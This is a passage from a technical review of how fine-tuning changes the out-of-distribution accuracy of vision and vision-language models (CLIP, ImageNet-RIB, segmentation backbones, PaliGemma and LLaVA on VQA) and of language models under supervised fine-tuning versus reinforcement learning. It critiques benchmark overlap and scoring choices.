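| FMoW, worst region | FMoW | 23.8 | +22.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | 60.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | ImageNet | 69.1 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | 70.5 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | 77.7 | −12.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | 89.0 | −9.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | +3.4 |

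Accuracy rose a lot in the two cases where it started low and fell only in cases where it started high, as the headroom account predicts. But it also rose on ImageNet-V2, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, where it started high. All three closely resemble the data the model was fine-tuned on, so most of what it learned carried over. On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning must have corrected at least 45% of the zero-shot model's mistakes.

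CLIP ViT-B/32 is an exception in the other direction on ImageNet-A. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured its zero-shot accuracy there at 28.3%, not far above the large model's score on FMoW. Yet three teams found that fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on ImageNet lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The fine-tuned model must therefore misclassify more than a third of the images that the zero-shot model classified correctly.

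The low score on ImageNet-A is a misleading measure of headroom. CLIP can already recognize most ImageNet classes and fails on these photographs because they are hard. On iWildCam, it does badly on ordinary examples, which are what fine-tuning provides. The rise in ID accuracy from fine-tuning may therefore be a better measure. For the large model, that rise was 37 points on iWildCam, 45 on FMoW and under 10 on ImageNet.

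Even this version cannot explain why one ImageNet run raised accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet-V2 and lowered it by 12 on ImageNet-A. The model, the training data and the ID gain were the same, but the test sets differed in how closely their images resembled the fine-tuning data. Starting accuracy seems to predict the result well when it is very low, but the kind of shift matters more for a model that already does the task well.

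### Other models fine-tuned on ImageNet

Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned several models other than CLIP on ImageNet. ALIGN resembles CLIP but was trained on a different collection of images and captions. BASIC, which comes in a medium and a large version, was also trained on images and text. A ViT-H was trained on class labels instead of captions, using JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images in about 18,000 classes. To get a zero-shot classifier from the ViT-H, Wortsman and colleagues matched 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT classes by hand and reused the corresponding parts of the model's final layer.

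| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, fine-tuned | Five shifts, zero-shot | Five shifts, fine-tuned | Change on the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 53.8 | −4.3 |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.6 | 86.2 | 73.4 | 68.6 | −4.8 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 88.2 | 74.6 | 75.0 | +0.4 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 86.2 | 74.5 | 73.2 | −1.3 |
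| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 87.5 | 84.1 | 76.3 | −7.8 |

Starting accuracy does not predict these changes well. ALIGN and the large CLIP model started within about a point of each other on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but the large CLIP model lost almost 5 points on the shifted sets, while ALIGN lost nothing on average. The smaller CLIP model had the lowest starting accuracy and still lost 4 points.

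The learning rate, rather than pre-training, may explain why ALIGN was more robust than CLIP here. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ALIGN and the JFT model with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixth of the rate they used for CLIP. For CLIP ViT-B/16, cutting the rate tenfold changed accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points, more than the difference between ALIGN and CLIP.

The two BASIC models are a fairer comparison, since both were fine-tuned with their original image–text training objective on half of the ImageNet training data. The large version started almost 10 points higher on the shifted sets and lost 7.8 points after fine-tuning, while the medium version lost 1.3. Fine-tuning also raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.9 points for the large version, compared with 4.8 for the medium one. This fits the headroom account well. The large version also lost 0.7 points on ImageNet-V2,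 where the other five models all gained.

Part of the pattern seen in CLIP holds for every model. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell for all six, by between 1 point (JFT) and 12 points (CLIP ViT-B/16). But on ObjectNet, the JFT model and BASIC-M improved while the other four got worse.

### ImageNet-RIB

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, to compare pre-trained models with the same procedure. It uses eight variants of ImageNet: V2, A, R, Sketch, ObjectNet, Cartoon, Drawing and C. Cartoon and Drawing are ImageNet photographs that software has redrawn in those styles, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. They fine-tune a model on one variant, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for every variant.

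If A_pre(j) is the accuracy on variant j before fine-tuning and A_i(j) the accuracy after fine-tuning on variant i, the score for that run is the average change over the other variants:

RI_i = (1/7) Σ_{j ≠ i} [A_i(j) − A_pre(j)]

The average of the eight scores is the mean robustness improvement, or mRI.

In the main experiments, all the models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet itself, so the "before" score is that of a finished ImageNet classifier and not a zero-shot score. Hwang and colleagues then trained each model for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simple training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.001. They later repeated some of the runs with AdamW, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, at a rate of 0.00001. The table gives average OOD accuracy for ViT-B/16 networks, calculated by adding the mRI to the starting average. (AugReg is a recipe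 with extra data augmentation and regularisation.)

| Pre-training data | Number of images | Before | After SGD | After AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | 1.3 million | 42.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 14 million | 57.8 | 52.3 | 55.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 60.6 | 22.6 | 54.9 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5 | 23.4 | 56.7 |

After fine-tuning with SGD, the models pre-trained on the most data were far less accurate than the one pre-trained on the least. The LAION-2B model lost 38.1 points, and runs with three different random seeds gave almost the same figure. Hwang and colleagues point out that its higher starting accuracy does not explain a loss this large, because the ImageNet-21K model started only a few points lower and lost just 5.5.

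They found the same pattern in CLIP models trained without the ImageNet stage and used with a zero-shot classifier. Three ViT-B/32 models were pre-trained on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images. Their average OOD accuracy before fine-tuning was 38.6%, 42.6% and 48.7%, and fine-tuning lowered it by 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points. The model with the most pre-training data went from first place to last. It also lost about two thirds of its accuracy, compared with about a fifth for the model with the least data, so its higher starting accuracy alone is unlikely to explain its larger drop.

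In the AdamW column, however, the LAION-2B model's loss shrinks from 38.1 points to 4.8, and the model finishes with the highest OOD accuracy of the four. It still learned the new task under this gentler setting, reaching 99.7% accuracy on the data it was fine-tuned on. The zero-shot CLIP models with the ViT-B/16 architecture lost 0.9 points (OpenAI's data), 2.2 (LAION-400M) and 2.6 (LAION-2B) under AdamW, compared with more than 30 each under SGD.

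Hwang and colleagues defend SGD at 0.001 as the standard setting for ImageNet classifiers. They also note that the two models with the most pre-training data still lost the most under AdamW, which is true of the four models in the table. This supports the claim that heavily pre-trained CLIP models lose somewhat more and are more sensitive to the training settings, but it isn't a reason to avoid them, because with suitable settings they still perform best or close to it.

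A low learning rate alone was not enough to preserve accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues cut the SGD rate to as little as 0.00005 and trained for longer, the LAION-2B model lost accuracy more slowly, but once it had fitted the new data, its accuracy was well below the ImageNet-21K model's. The results were worse with AdamW at a rate of 0.001, where the zero-shot CLIP models lost about 50 points and did not learn the fine-tuning data properly.

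The network design also matters. When fine-tuned with SGD, a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) pre-trained on LAION-2B with captions lost 16.9 points, while a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on the same dataset lost 37.4, so the size of the pre-training data cannot explain the gap.

### The fine-tuning data in ImageNet-RIB

These losses are much larger than those in the usual ImageNet experiment, probably partly because the fine-tuning sets are small. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images and ImageNet-R has 30,000, compared with 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B CLIP model on random subsets of the ImageNet training set and found that smaller subsets reduced accuracy more, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets.

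They also ruled out the unusual style of the images as the main cause. They fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's validation set, which contains ordinary photographs of the same kind as those the models had already trained on. The LAION-2B model still lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R and 16.2 on ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-1K model *gained* 2.9 points on ImageNet-R and 0.4 on ImageNet-V2 from the same images. (These runs used SGD at 0.001 too, so the settings may be responsible for much of the loss.)

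For a model that handles fine-tuning well, OOD accuracy can rise or fall depending on the fine-tuning set. The ImageNet-1K model with AugReg gained 5.9 points on the other variants after fine-tuning on ImageNet-C and 4.4 after fine-tuning on Sketch, but lost 4.0 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A and 2.7 after ObjectNet. ImageNet-C includes many kinds of image corruption at several strengths, which may be why it helped so much with the other artificially altered sets.

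Weight interpolation worked well for CLIP on ImageNet, but its usual setting, an equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights, still left the LAION-2B model 21.6 points below its starting accuracy. Raising the original weights' share to 90% reduced the drop to 2.4 points, but Hwang and colleagues chose that proportion using the test results.

### What kind of pre-training data helps

Larger pre-training datasets are usually also more varied, so comparing existing pre-trained models cannot show whether size or variety matters. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, separated the two by pre-training many networks, changing one property of the data at a time, and then fine-tuning each network on iWildCam. They measured effective robustness against two reference lines, one from networks trained only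 on iWildCam's 129,000 images and the other from networks pre-trained on all of ImageNet.

The number of pre-training images mattered most. Pre-training on 5,000 ImageNet images gave about the same robustness as no pre-training, but 25,000 images clearly improved robustness, and more images improved it further. The results were similar with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

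The variety of the images mattered surprisingly little. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many classes, each with a quarter as many images, made no difference. In a second experiment, drawing each class from more subclasses (more breeds of dog, for example) while keeping the labels and the number of images the same also had no effect.

Even the subject of the pre-training images hardly mattered. Ramanujan and colleagues pre-trained one set of networks on ImageNet's 400 animal classes and another on its 600 object classes, each with about 600,000 images. iWildCam contains only animals, yet both sets had roughly the same effective robustness after fine-tuning, although the animal networks had slightly higher F1 scores. Only about 1% of the images in a sample with expert labels showed both an animal and an object, so animals in the background of the object pictures are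 unlikely to explain the similar robustness. The networks seem to have carried over general visual features rather than features specific to animals, which is at least compatible with Miller and colleagues' idea about viewpoint.

Merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 lowered robustness slightly, and merging them into 17 lowered it further. But networks pre-trained with only 5 broad classes were still clearly more robust than those trained from scratch. Pre-training on images of fractals, which show no real objects, also helped a little, but much less than pre-training on natural images, even when there were ten times as many fractal images.

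This need not contradict ImageNet-RIB, where more pre-training data went with larger losses. A network can benefit from more pre-training data and still lose more of that benefit during fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch, and their main results don't measure a drop from a zero-shot score. Their largest pre-training sets also have only about 1.3 million images, the size of the smallest in the ImageNet-RIB table.

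The benefit on iWildCam also lasted. Andreassen and colleagues had found a late decline in effective robustness, but Ramanujan and colleagues saw no particular trend over 12 epochs. Their networks stayed close to the line for ImageNet pre-training throughout, well above the line for training from scratch. So the decline seen in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments does not occur in every case.

### Street scenes

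In semantic segmentation, the model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian, rather than giving the whole image one label as in classification. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, trained segmentation models on GTAV, a set of scenes from a video game, and tested them on three sets of real street photographs: Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. This is a large shift, because the fine-tuning data contains no photographs of real streets.

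The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the average of the IoU over all classes. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels labeled as that class in both the model's output and the correct answer, divided by the number labeled as that class in at least one of them. For example, if a model labels 100 pixels as "car", 100 pixels really are car, and 50 pixels are in both groups, the IoU for that class is 50/150, or 33%.

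Wei and colleagues compared five pre-trained backbones, each either frozen or fully fine-tuned:

| Backbone | How it learned | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 43.0 | 54.2 | +11.2 |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 52.4 | 51.1 | −1.3 |
| SAM | Segmenting images on request | 54.2 | 56.9 | +2.7 |
| EVA02 | Filling in hidden parts, using CLIP's features | 56.2 | 60.9 | +4.7 |
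| DINOv2 | Images alone, without labels or captions | 61.1 | 61.7 | +0.6 |

Wei and colleagues trained a decode head in every case, because these backbones cannot produce the required labels on their own. The frozen setting is therefore closer to linear probing than to zero-shot use, and comparing it with full fine-tuning cannot show a drop from a zero-shot score.

Full fine-tuning improved on the frozen score for four of the five backbones. MAE, which had the weakest frozen score, gained the most, and DINOv2, which had the strongest, gained very little, as one would expect if weaker backbones have more room to improve. CLIP was an exception, because it had the second-weakest frozen score but was the only backbone to get worse. Its loss was small but appeared on all three sets of street photographs, as did DINOv2's even smaller gain.

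This is some evidence that CLIP's features are easier to damage than those of other models, or that fine-tuning on game images disturbs the way CLIP's features transfer to new scenes. The evidence is not strong, because the difference is only 1.3 points and a different learning rate might well remove it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that results for CLIP hold for image models in general.

Wei and colleagues' own method, Rein, keeps the backbone frozen and trains small additional components between its layers. It averaged 57.4 with CLIP, 6.3 points above full fine-tuning, and 64.3 with DINOv2, 2.6 points above. With MAE the two methods were nearly tied, at 54.3 and 54.2. LoRA scored 62.7 with DINOv2, a point above full fine-tuning, but its 55.5 with EVA02 was worse than leaving the backbone frozen.

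## What happens when a vision-language model is fine-tuned to answer questions about images?

Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on shifted data, often by 10 points or more. In the main experiment, PaliGemma improved on all nine shifted test sets. But the size of the gains is misleading, because several of the nine sets reuse questions from the collection that supplied the training data, and some of the improvement probably comes from learning what kind of answer the tests require.

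In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about an image, such as "What color is the cat?" PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with about three billion weights, writes its answer as text, whereas CLIP can only choose from a list of captions.

### The nine test sets

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, fine-tuned PaliGemma on VQAv2, which has 443,752 training questions and 214,354 validation questions about everyday photographs. Ten people answered each question. If n of them gave the same answer as the model, the model scores

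min(n / 3, 1)

so an answer that three people gave gets full marks. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Test set | What differs from VQAv2 | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | Nothing | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| IV-VQA | Image: an irrelevant object is missing | 64.0 | 94.4 |
| CV-VQA | Image: one of the objects to count is missing | 44.7 | 69.4 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Question: same meaning, other words | 50.1 | 78.9 |
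| VQA-CP v2 | Answer: a different mix for each type of question | 54.3 | 86.2 |
| VQA-CE | Image and question: common shortcuts give a wrong answer | 30.7 | 71.7 |
| AdVQA | Adversarial: people wrote questions that a model got wrong | 30.5 | 49.8 |
| Average of the six near sets | | 45.7 | 75.1 |
| TextVQA | Far: the model must read text in the image | 14.9 | 42.1 |
| VizWiz | Far: users' own photographs, often of poor quality | 16.8 | 22.9 |
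| OK-VQA | Far: the answer requires outside knowledge | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Average of the three far sets | | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| Average of all nine | | 37.2 | 62.6 |

The far sets all have new questions. TextVQA and VizWiz also have new images, while OK-VQA uses photographs from COCO, as VQAv2 does. The average gain from fine-tuning was 18 points on the far sets, compared with 29 on the near sets.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, report identical scores. The two papers come from the same group and describe one experiment, so the second doesn't count as a replication.

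### LoRA and full fine-tuning

These scores come from LoRA, not full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues applied it only to PaliGemma's attention layers, which combine information from different words and parts of the image. The second paper nevertheless sums up the result as "Full fine-tuning improves zero-shot performance". LoRA limits how much training can change the pre-trained model, so it could have prevented a drop in performance that full fine-tuning would have caused.

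Huang and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning, but on only 10% of VQAv2:

| Method | VQAv2 | Near sets | Far sets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Linear probing | 86.8 | 59.6 | 24.2 | 47.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.8 | 60.7 | 26.6 | 49.3 |
| Full fine-tuning with FTP | 95.4 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 53.7 |

Full fine-tuning raised average out-of-distribution accuracy by 12 points. That is about half the gain from LoRA, but the LoRA model was trained on ten times as much data, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

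The 95.8% on VQAv2, reached with a tenth of the data, is hard to believe. It is 9.5 points higher than the LoRA model's score, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists 86.1% as the best result from a specialist model, which had 55 billion weights. The fully fine-tuned model may have scored so high because it trained on some of the validation questions, since Huang and colleagues say they sampled 10% of "the VQAv2 training and validation set". If so, the score partly measures memory, and the near average may too, because some of the near sets contain validation questions. The far sets have their own questions, which avoids this problem, and full fine-tuning raised the average there by 6.5 points.

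The last row of the table suggests that plain fine-tuning does some harm even when the net effect is positive. FTP, which limits how far each layer's weights can move from their pre-trained values, raised accuracy on the far sets by 6 points. With LoRA, FTP raised the far average from 37.8% to 42.0% but lowered accuracy on VQAv2 from 86.3% to 81.8%.

DiGraP, the method that Huang and colleagues introduce in the second paper, is more selective. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights, θ the current weights, and g₁ the gradient of the error on the task. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −g₁. Write g₂ = θ − θ₀ for the displacement so far. If g₁·g₂ is negative, the next step would take the weights further from where they started, and DiGraP replaces the gradient with

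g = g₁ − ω (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

DiGraP removes all of the outward part of the step at ω = 1 and none of it at ω = 0. ω starts at zero and adjusts during training. On the nine VQA datasets, DiGraP with LoRA averaged 63.5%, less than a point above plain LoRA, so DiGraP had little lost accuracy to recover.

### Overlap with VQAv2

VQA-CP v2 is probably not a shifted test set in this experiment. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built it by pooling VQAv2's training and validation questions and dividing them again. They grouped the questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each whole group in either the new training set or the new test set. As a result, the most common answer to "What color is the banana?" is "yellow" in the training set and "green" in the test set, according to *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021). A model that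 has learned to answer "yellow" regardless of the image will do badly. Agrawal and colleagues found that one widely used model of the time scored 52.0% on VQAv2 and 25.0% on VQA-CP v2.

VQA-CP measures out-of-distribution accuracy only if the model trains on VQA-CP's own training set. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) points out that models trained on VQAv2 need retraining before they are evaluated on VQA-CP. Huang and colleagues instead trained on VQAv2's training set, which contains both the yellow bananas and the green ones. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) explains that VQAv2 is split at random, so there is no significant shift between its parts.

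The model must also have trained on some of the test questions. VQA-CP v2 has 219,928 test questions, but VQAv2 has only 214,354 validation questions, so at least 5,574 of the test questions come from VQAv2's training set. The real number is probably far higher, because training questions make up 67% of VQAv2's combined training and validation questions. If the VQA-CP v2 test set has the same share, the model had already trained on about 148,000 of its questions.

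Fine-tuning raised PaliGemma's accuracy from 54.3% to 86.2% on VQA-CP v2 and from 54.4% to 86.3% on VQAv2, as one would expect if VQA-CP v2 had no distribution shift. It is a little surprising that the fine-tuned model didn't score higher on VQA-CP v2 than on VQAv2, since it had probably seen many of the VQA-CP v2 questions. Either it memorised very little, or the training data here also included validation questions.

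Huang and colleagues' own measure of shift gives the same picture. They turned each example into a vector z, using the fine-tuned model's internal representation of the image and question, and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the training data:

S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average training vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training vectors spread out in each direction. A large S means that an example is unusual compared with the training data. The average distance was 34.81 for both VQAv2's validation set and VQA-CP v2, and about 46 for TextVQA and VizWiz. The two sets with edited images, IV-VQA and CV-VQA, were closer to the training data than the validation set was.

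Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, made those edited images by erasing objects with software. For IV-VQA, they erased something that doesn't matter to the question, such as a person when the question is about the colour of a surfboard. For CV-VQA, they erased one of the objects in a counting question, so the correct answer drops by one. The sizes of the two sets match the number of edited examples they made from VQAv2's validation images. They kept only IV-VQA questions on which all ten people agreed, which leaves out the ambiguous ones. That may explain why PaliGemma scored higher on this "shifted" set than on VQAv2, both before and after fine-tuning.

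VQA-CE is a more informative test, even though all of its images and questions come from VQAv2's validation set. Dancette and colleagues searched the training set for simple rules that predict the answer. One rule, which was right 98% of the time, is to answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. They then collected the validation questions that these rules get wrong, such as one about a soccer field in the background of a picture with a racket in it. VQA-CE is therefore best thought of as a hard 30% of the ordinary test. Still, PaliGemma gained 41 points on it, more than on any other set, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had mainly taught the model such shortcuts.

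A smaller problem with VQA-CE is that Huang and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep using VQAv2's validation set, which includes the VQA-CE questions. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) criticises the similar practice of selecting models on the VQA-CP test set, because in real use nobody has the shifted data in advance.

None of this changes the main result. Average accuracy across AdVQA and the three far sets, which all have new questions, rose from 22.7% to 40.8%.

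### Training on GQA

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma with LoRA on 10% of GQA instead of on VQAv2. Software generated GQA's questions from descriptions of the objects in each image and how they relate. The near test set was GQA-OOD, which contains GQA questions with rare answers. VQAv2 and the nine datasets used with it now all counted as far test sets.

| Method | GQA | GQA-OOD | VQAv2 | VQAv2's six near sets | VQAv2's three far sets |
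|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 41.4 | 29.3 | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| LoRA | 67.0 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 57.1 | 23.4 |
| Linear probing | 61.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 39.6 | 14.4 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 61.5 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 43.9 | 15.0 |

LoRA improved the scores in every column. This result is better evidence of a real OOD gain than the VQAv2 experiment, since training on GQA can't have taught the model the VQAv2 answers directly. But the gain on the last three sets was only 3.3 points.

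Linear probing lowered accuracy by about 6 points on both groups of shifted VQAv2 sets. Kumar and colleagues found the reverse on average for image classifiers, where linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on OOD data. Their proposed remedy, which starts with linear probing and then trains more weights, also left both groups below zero-shot accuracy.

The reversal may occur because the final layer does a different job in the two kinds of model, though nobody has tested this explanation. An image classifier usually gets a new final layer for the new task. PaliGemma's final layer already exists, and it assigns a score to every word the model could write next. If training changes only that layer, the model can adapt to GQA only by changing how it scores words. Those changes then affect its answers to every other question, including ones that need words GQA rarely uses.

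### Answer format

LLaVA, another model that writes text about images, seems to improve greatly. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7B with LoRA on 10% of VQAv2. Its score on VQAv2 rose from 3.3% to 72.5%, and its average on the nine shifted sets rose from 2.5% to 49.6%.

LLaVA is much better at answering questions about everyday photographs than a score of 3.3% suggests. Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024), in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, scored its answers on VQAv2's validation set in two ways. LLaVA scored 0.0% when the whole reply had to match a human answer exactly, and 55.7% when the reply only had to contain the answer. On GQA, the two scores were 0.0% and 41.6%.

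The difference is that LLaVA answers in full sentences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an early version of the model was asked the colour of a man's shirt and replied "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When also told to use a single word or phrase, it replied "Yellow." Both answers are correct, but only the second passes an exact-match test. Liu and colleagues, who include LLaVA's original developers, acknowledge that the original model does poorly on tests that require short answers. It also tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which is a more substantive weakness.

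Looser scoring gives full marks to a reply that lists several possible answers, even if only one of them is right. But it agrees with human judgment much better than exact matching does. For LLaVA's answers, Ging and colleagues found that human ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the looser score and zero with exact matching.

If LLaVA really started near 55.7%, fine-tuning raised its VQAv2 accuracy by roughly 17 points rather than 69. The nine shifted sets have no looser zero-shot score, so it's impossible to say how much of the 47-point gain is new ability, or even whether any of it is. PaliGemma's zero-shot scores are too high for answer format to explain all of its gain, but format may explain some of it, since Huang and colleagues report only the strict score.

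A model could also lose the ability to give explanations and still do well on all nine shifted sets, because they test only short answers. Liu and colleagues show InstructBLIP, whose training data included VQAv2, answering only "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether a picture is unusual.

VQA training may also make models worse at recognising specific objects. Ging and colleagues showed models cropped ImageNet photographs and asked what was in them. BLIP-2, which had no VQA training, got 54.5% right, and the corresponding version of InstructBLIP got 41.1%. On VQAv2, InstructBLIP did better, scoring 73.2% to BLIP-2's 63.1%. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from how specific the answers were ("dog" instead of "Newfoundland dog"). When Ging and colleagues followed up wrong answers by asking what type of object it was, the gap shrank from 13 points to 9. The two models differ in more than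 their VQA training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

### DomainNet as a question

To get closer to image classification, Huang and colleagues turned DomainNet, a classification dataset, into a question-answering task. DomainNet has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The researchers trained PaliGemma with LoRA on the photographs only, using the question "What is in the image?" and the class name as the answer, and tested it on the other five styles.

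Following Ging and colleagues, they scored the model's replies without requiring an exact match. They ran each reply and all 345 class names through the text encoder of a CLIP-like model and counted the reply as correct if the right class name was the closest to it. In Ging and colleagues' example, this method accepts "a mountain lion" for the class "cougar".

| Test images | PaliGemma, zero-shot | PaliGemma, LoRA | LLaVA, zero-shot | LLaVA, LoRA |
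|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ID) | 64.1 | 92.6 | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Sketches | 39.0 | 70.7 | 53.5 | 63.9 |
| Paintings | 39.8 | 71.2 | 56.2 | 59.5 |
| Infographics | 28.9 | 54.8 | 37.9 | 45.5 |
| Clip art | 57.9 | 82.7 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Quick drawings | 3.3 | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Average of the five OOD styles | 33.8 | 59.6 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

With looser scoring, LLaVA's zero-shot accuracy on photographs is 67.7%, slightly higher than PaliGemma's. This is further evidence that LLaVA's 3.3% on VQAv2 was due to format. Its OOD gain is also much smaller, at 7 points, with 3 on paintings and almost none on quick drawings. Linear probing again did worse than zero-shot, lowering LLaVA's OOD accuracy from 44.3% to 40.8%.

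PaliGemma's 26-point gain may come partly from learning the list of classes. Zero-shot CLIP picks from a list of class names, but zero-shot PaliGemma is not given one, so its answer can be true of the picture and still be marked wrong. Fine-tuning on the photographs teaches it to answer with one of 345 names, which are the same for sketches and paintings. Its accuracy on sketches could therefore rise even if it got no better at recognizing what they show. Giving the zero-shot model the list of names in its question would help check this, but Huang and colleagues did not report doing so.

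### Why weight interpolation lowered accuracy

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights made PaliGemma worse than plain fine-tuning did on all nine VQA sets and all five DomainNet styles, even though it had worked well for CLIP on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues used an equal average, which with LoRA means keeping half of the trained addition to the weights.

The table compares the averaged model with the midpoint of the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores:

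| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Midpoint of the two scores | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 54.4 | 86.3 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| Near VQA sets | 45.7 | 75.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Far VQA sets | 20.1 | 37.8 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| DomainNet photographs | 64.1 | 92.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| DomainNet, five other styles | 33.8 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 52.9 |

The averaged model scores 1 to 6 points above the midpoint in every row, much as it did for CLIP. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet shifts, the two original models' scores were only about 4 points apart, so a small gain over the midpoint was enough to beat both. On the VQA sets they are 25 points apart, so a similar gain leaves the averaged model far below the fine-tuned one.

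Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation, but their claim that averaging only works if fine-tuning has reduced robustness is too strong. Averaging still helped CLIP on the FMoW satellite images, even though fine-tuning alone had already raised OOD accuracy by 22 points. A large gap between the two models therefore makes it harder for averaging to help, but doesn't rule it out. The pre-trained and fine-tuned CLIP models may have made more complementary mistakes on satellite images than the two versions of PaliGemma do here.

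Huang and colleagues also report only one mixture, an equal average. Because the zero-shot model is so weak, keeping 80% or 90% of the fine-tuned change would make more sense and might match or beat plain fine-tuning.

For LLaVA on VQAv2, the averaged model scored 9.1% on the far sets, below the midpoint of 14.7%. Answer format could be the reason, since one of the two models writes sentences and the other writes single words, and an answer in between may fail an exact-match test. This is a guess, because the scores don't show what the averaged model wrote.

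### The comparison with CLIP

Huang and colleagues contrast their DomainNet result with image classification, where they say "doing the same" lowers OOD accuracy below zero-shot. They did not run that comparison themselves but cite Wortsman and colleagues, whose best-known drops in OOD accuracy come from fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues used a different model (PaliGemma), a different dataset (DomainNet), and LoRA, which changes far fewer weights. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome.

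A CLIP model fine-tuned on DomainNet photographs as an ordinary classifier averaged 49.8% on four of the other styles, compared with 42.0% for a linear probe. The paper suggests that question answering is safer than classification because it keeps the pre-training objective. But the paper gives no zero-shot score for CLIP on the same images, so there may be no loss to explain, because we can't tell whether fine-tuning as a classifier lowered the model's accuracy.

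## Do fine-tuned language models fail on altered versions of the task they learned?

Fine-tuned language models often fail on altered versions of a task if its rules never changed during training. In the best-known experiment, a navigation model's accuracy under changed rules fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after further fine-tuning on the original rules. Such models seem to fail mainly because they keep following the old rules, even though they can still do the task. Training on varied rules largely prevents this but doesn't help with every kind of change.

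The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to reproduce given answers. The model writes an answer y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and SFT adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt. This loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the given answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL) from checked answers, the model instead writes its own attempts, and a program scores them. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

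### A card game and a walking route

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. In one, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the altered version, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand included at least one of them. Each prompt included the rule for the face cards' values.

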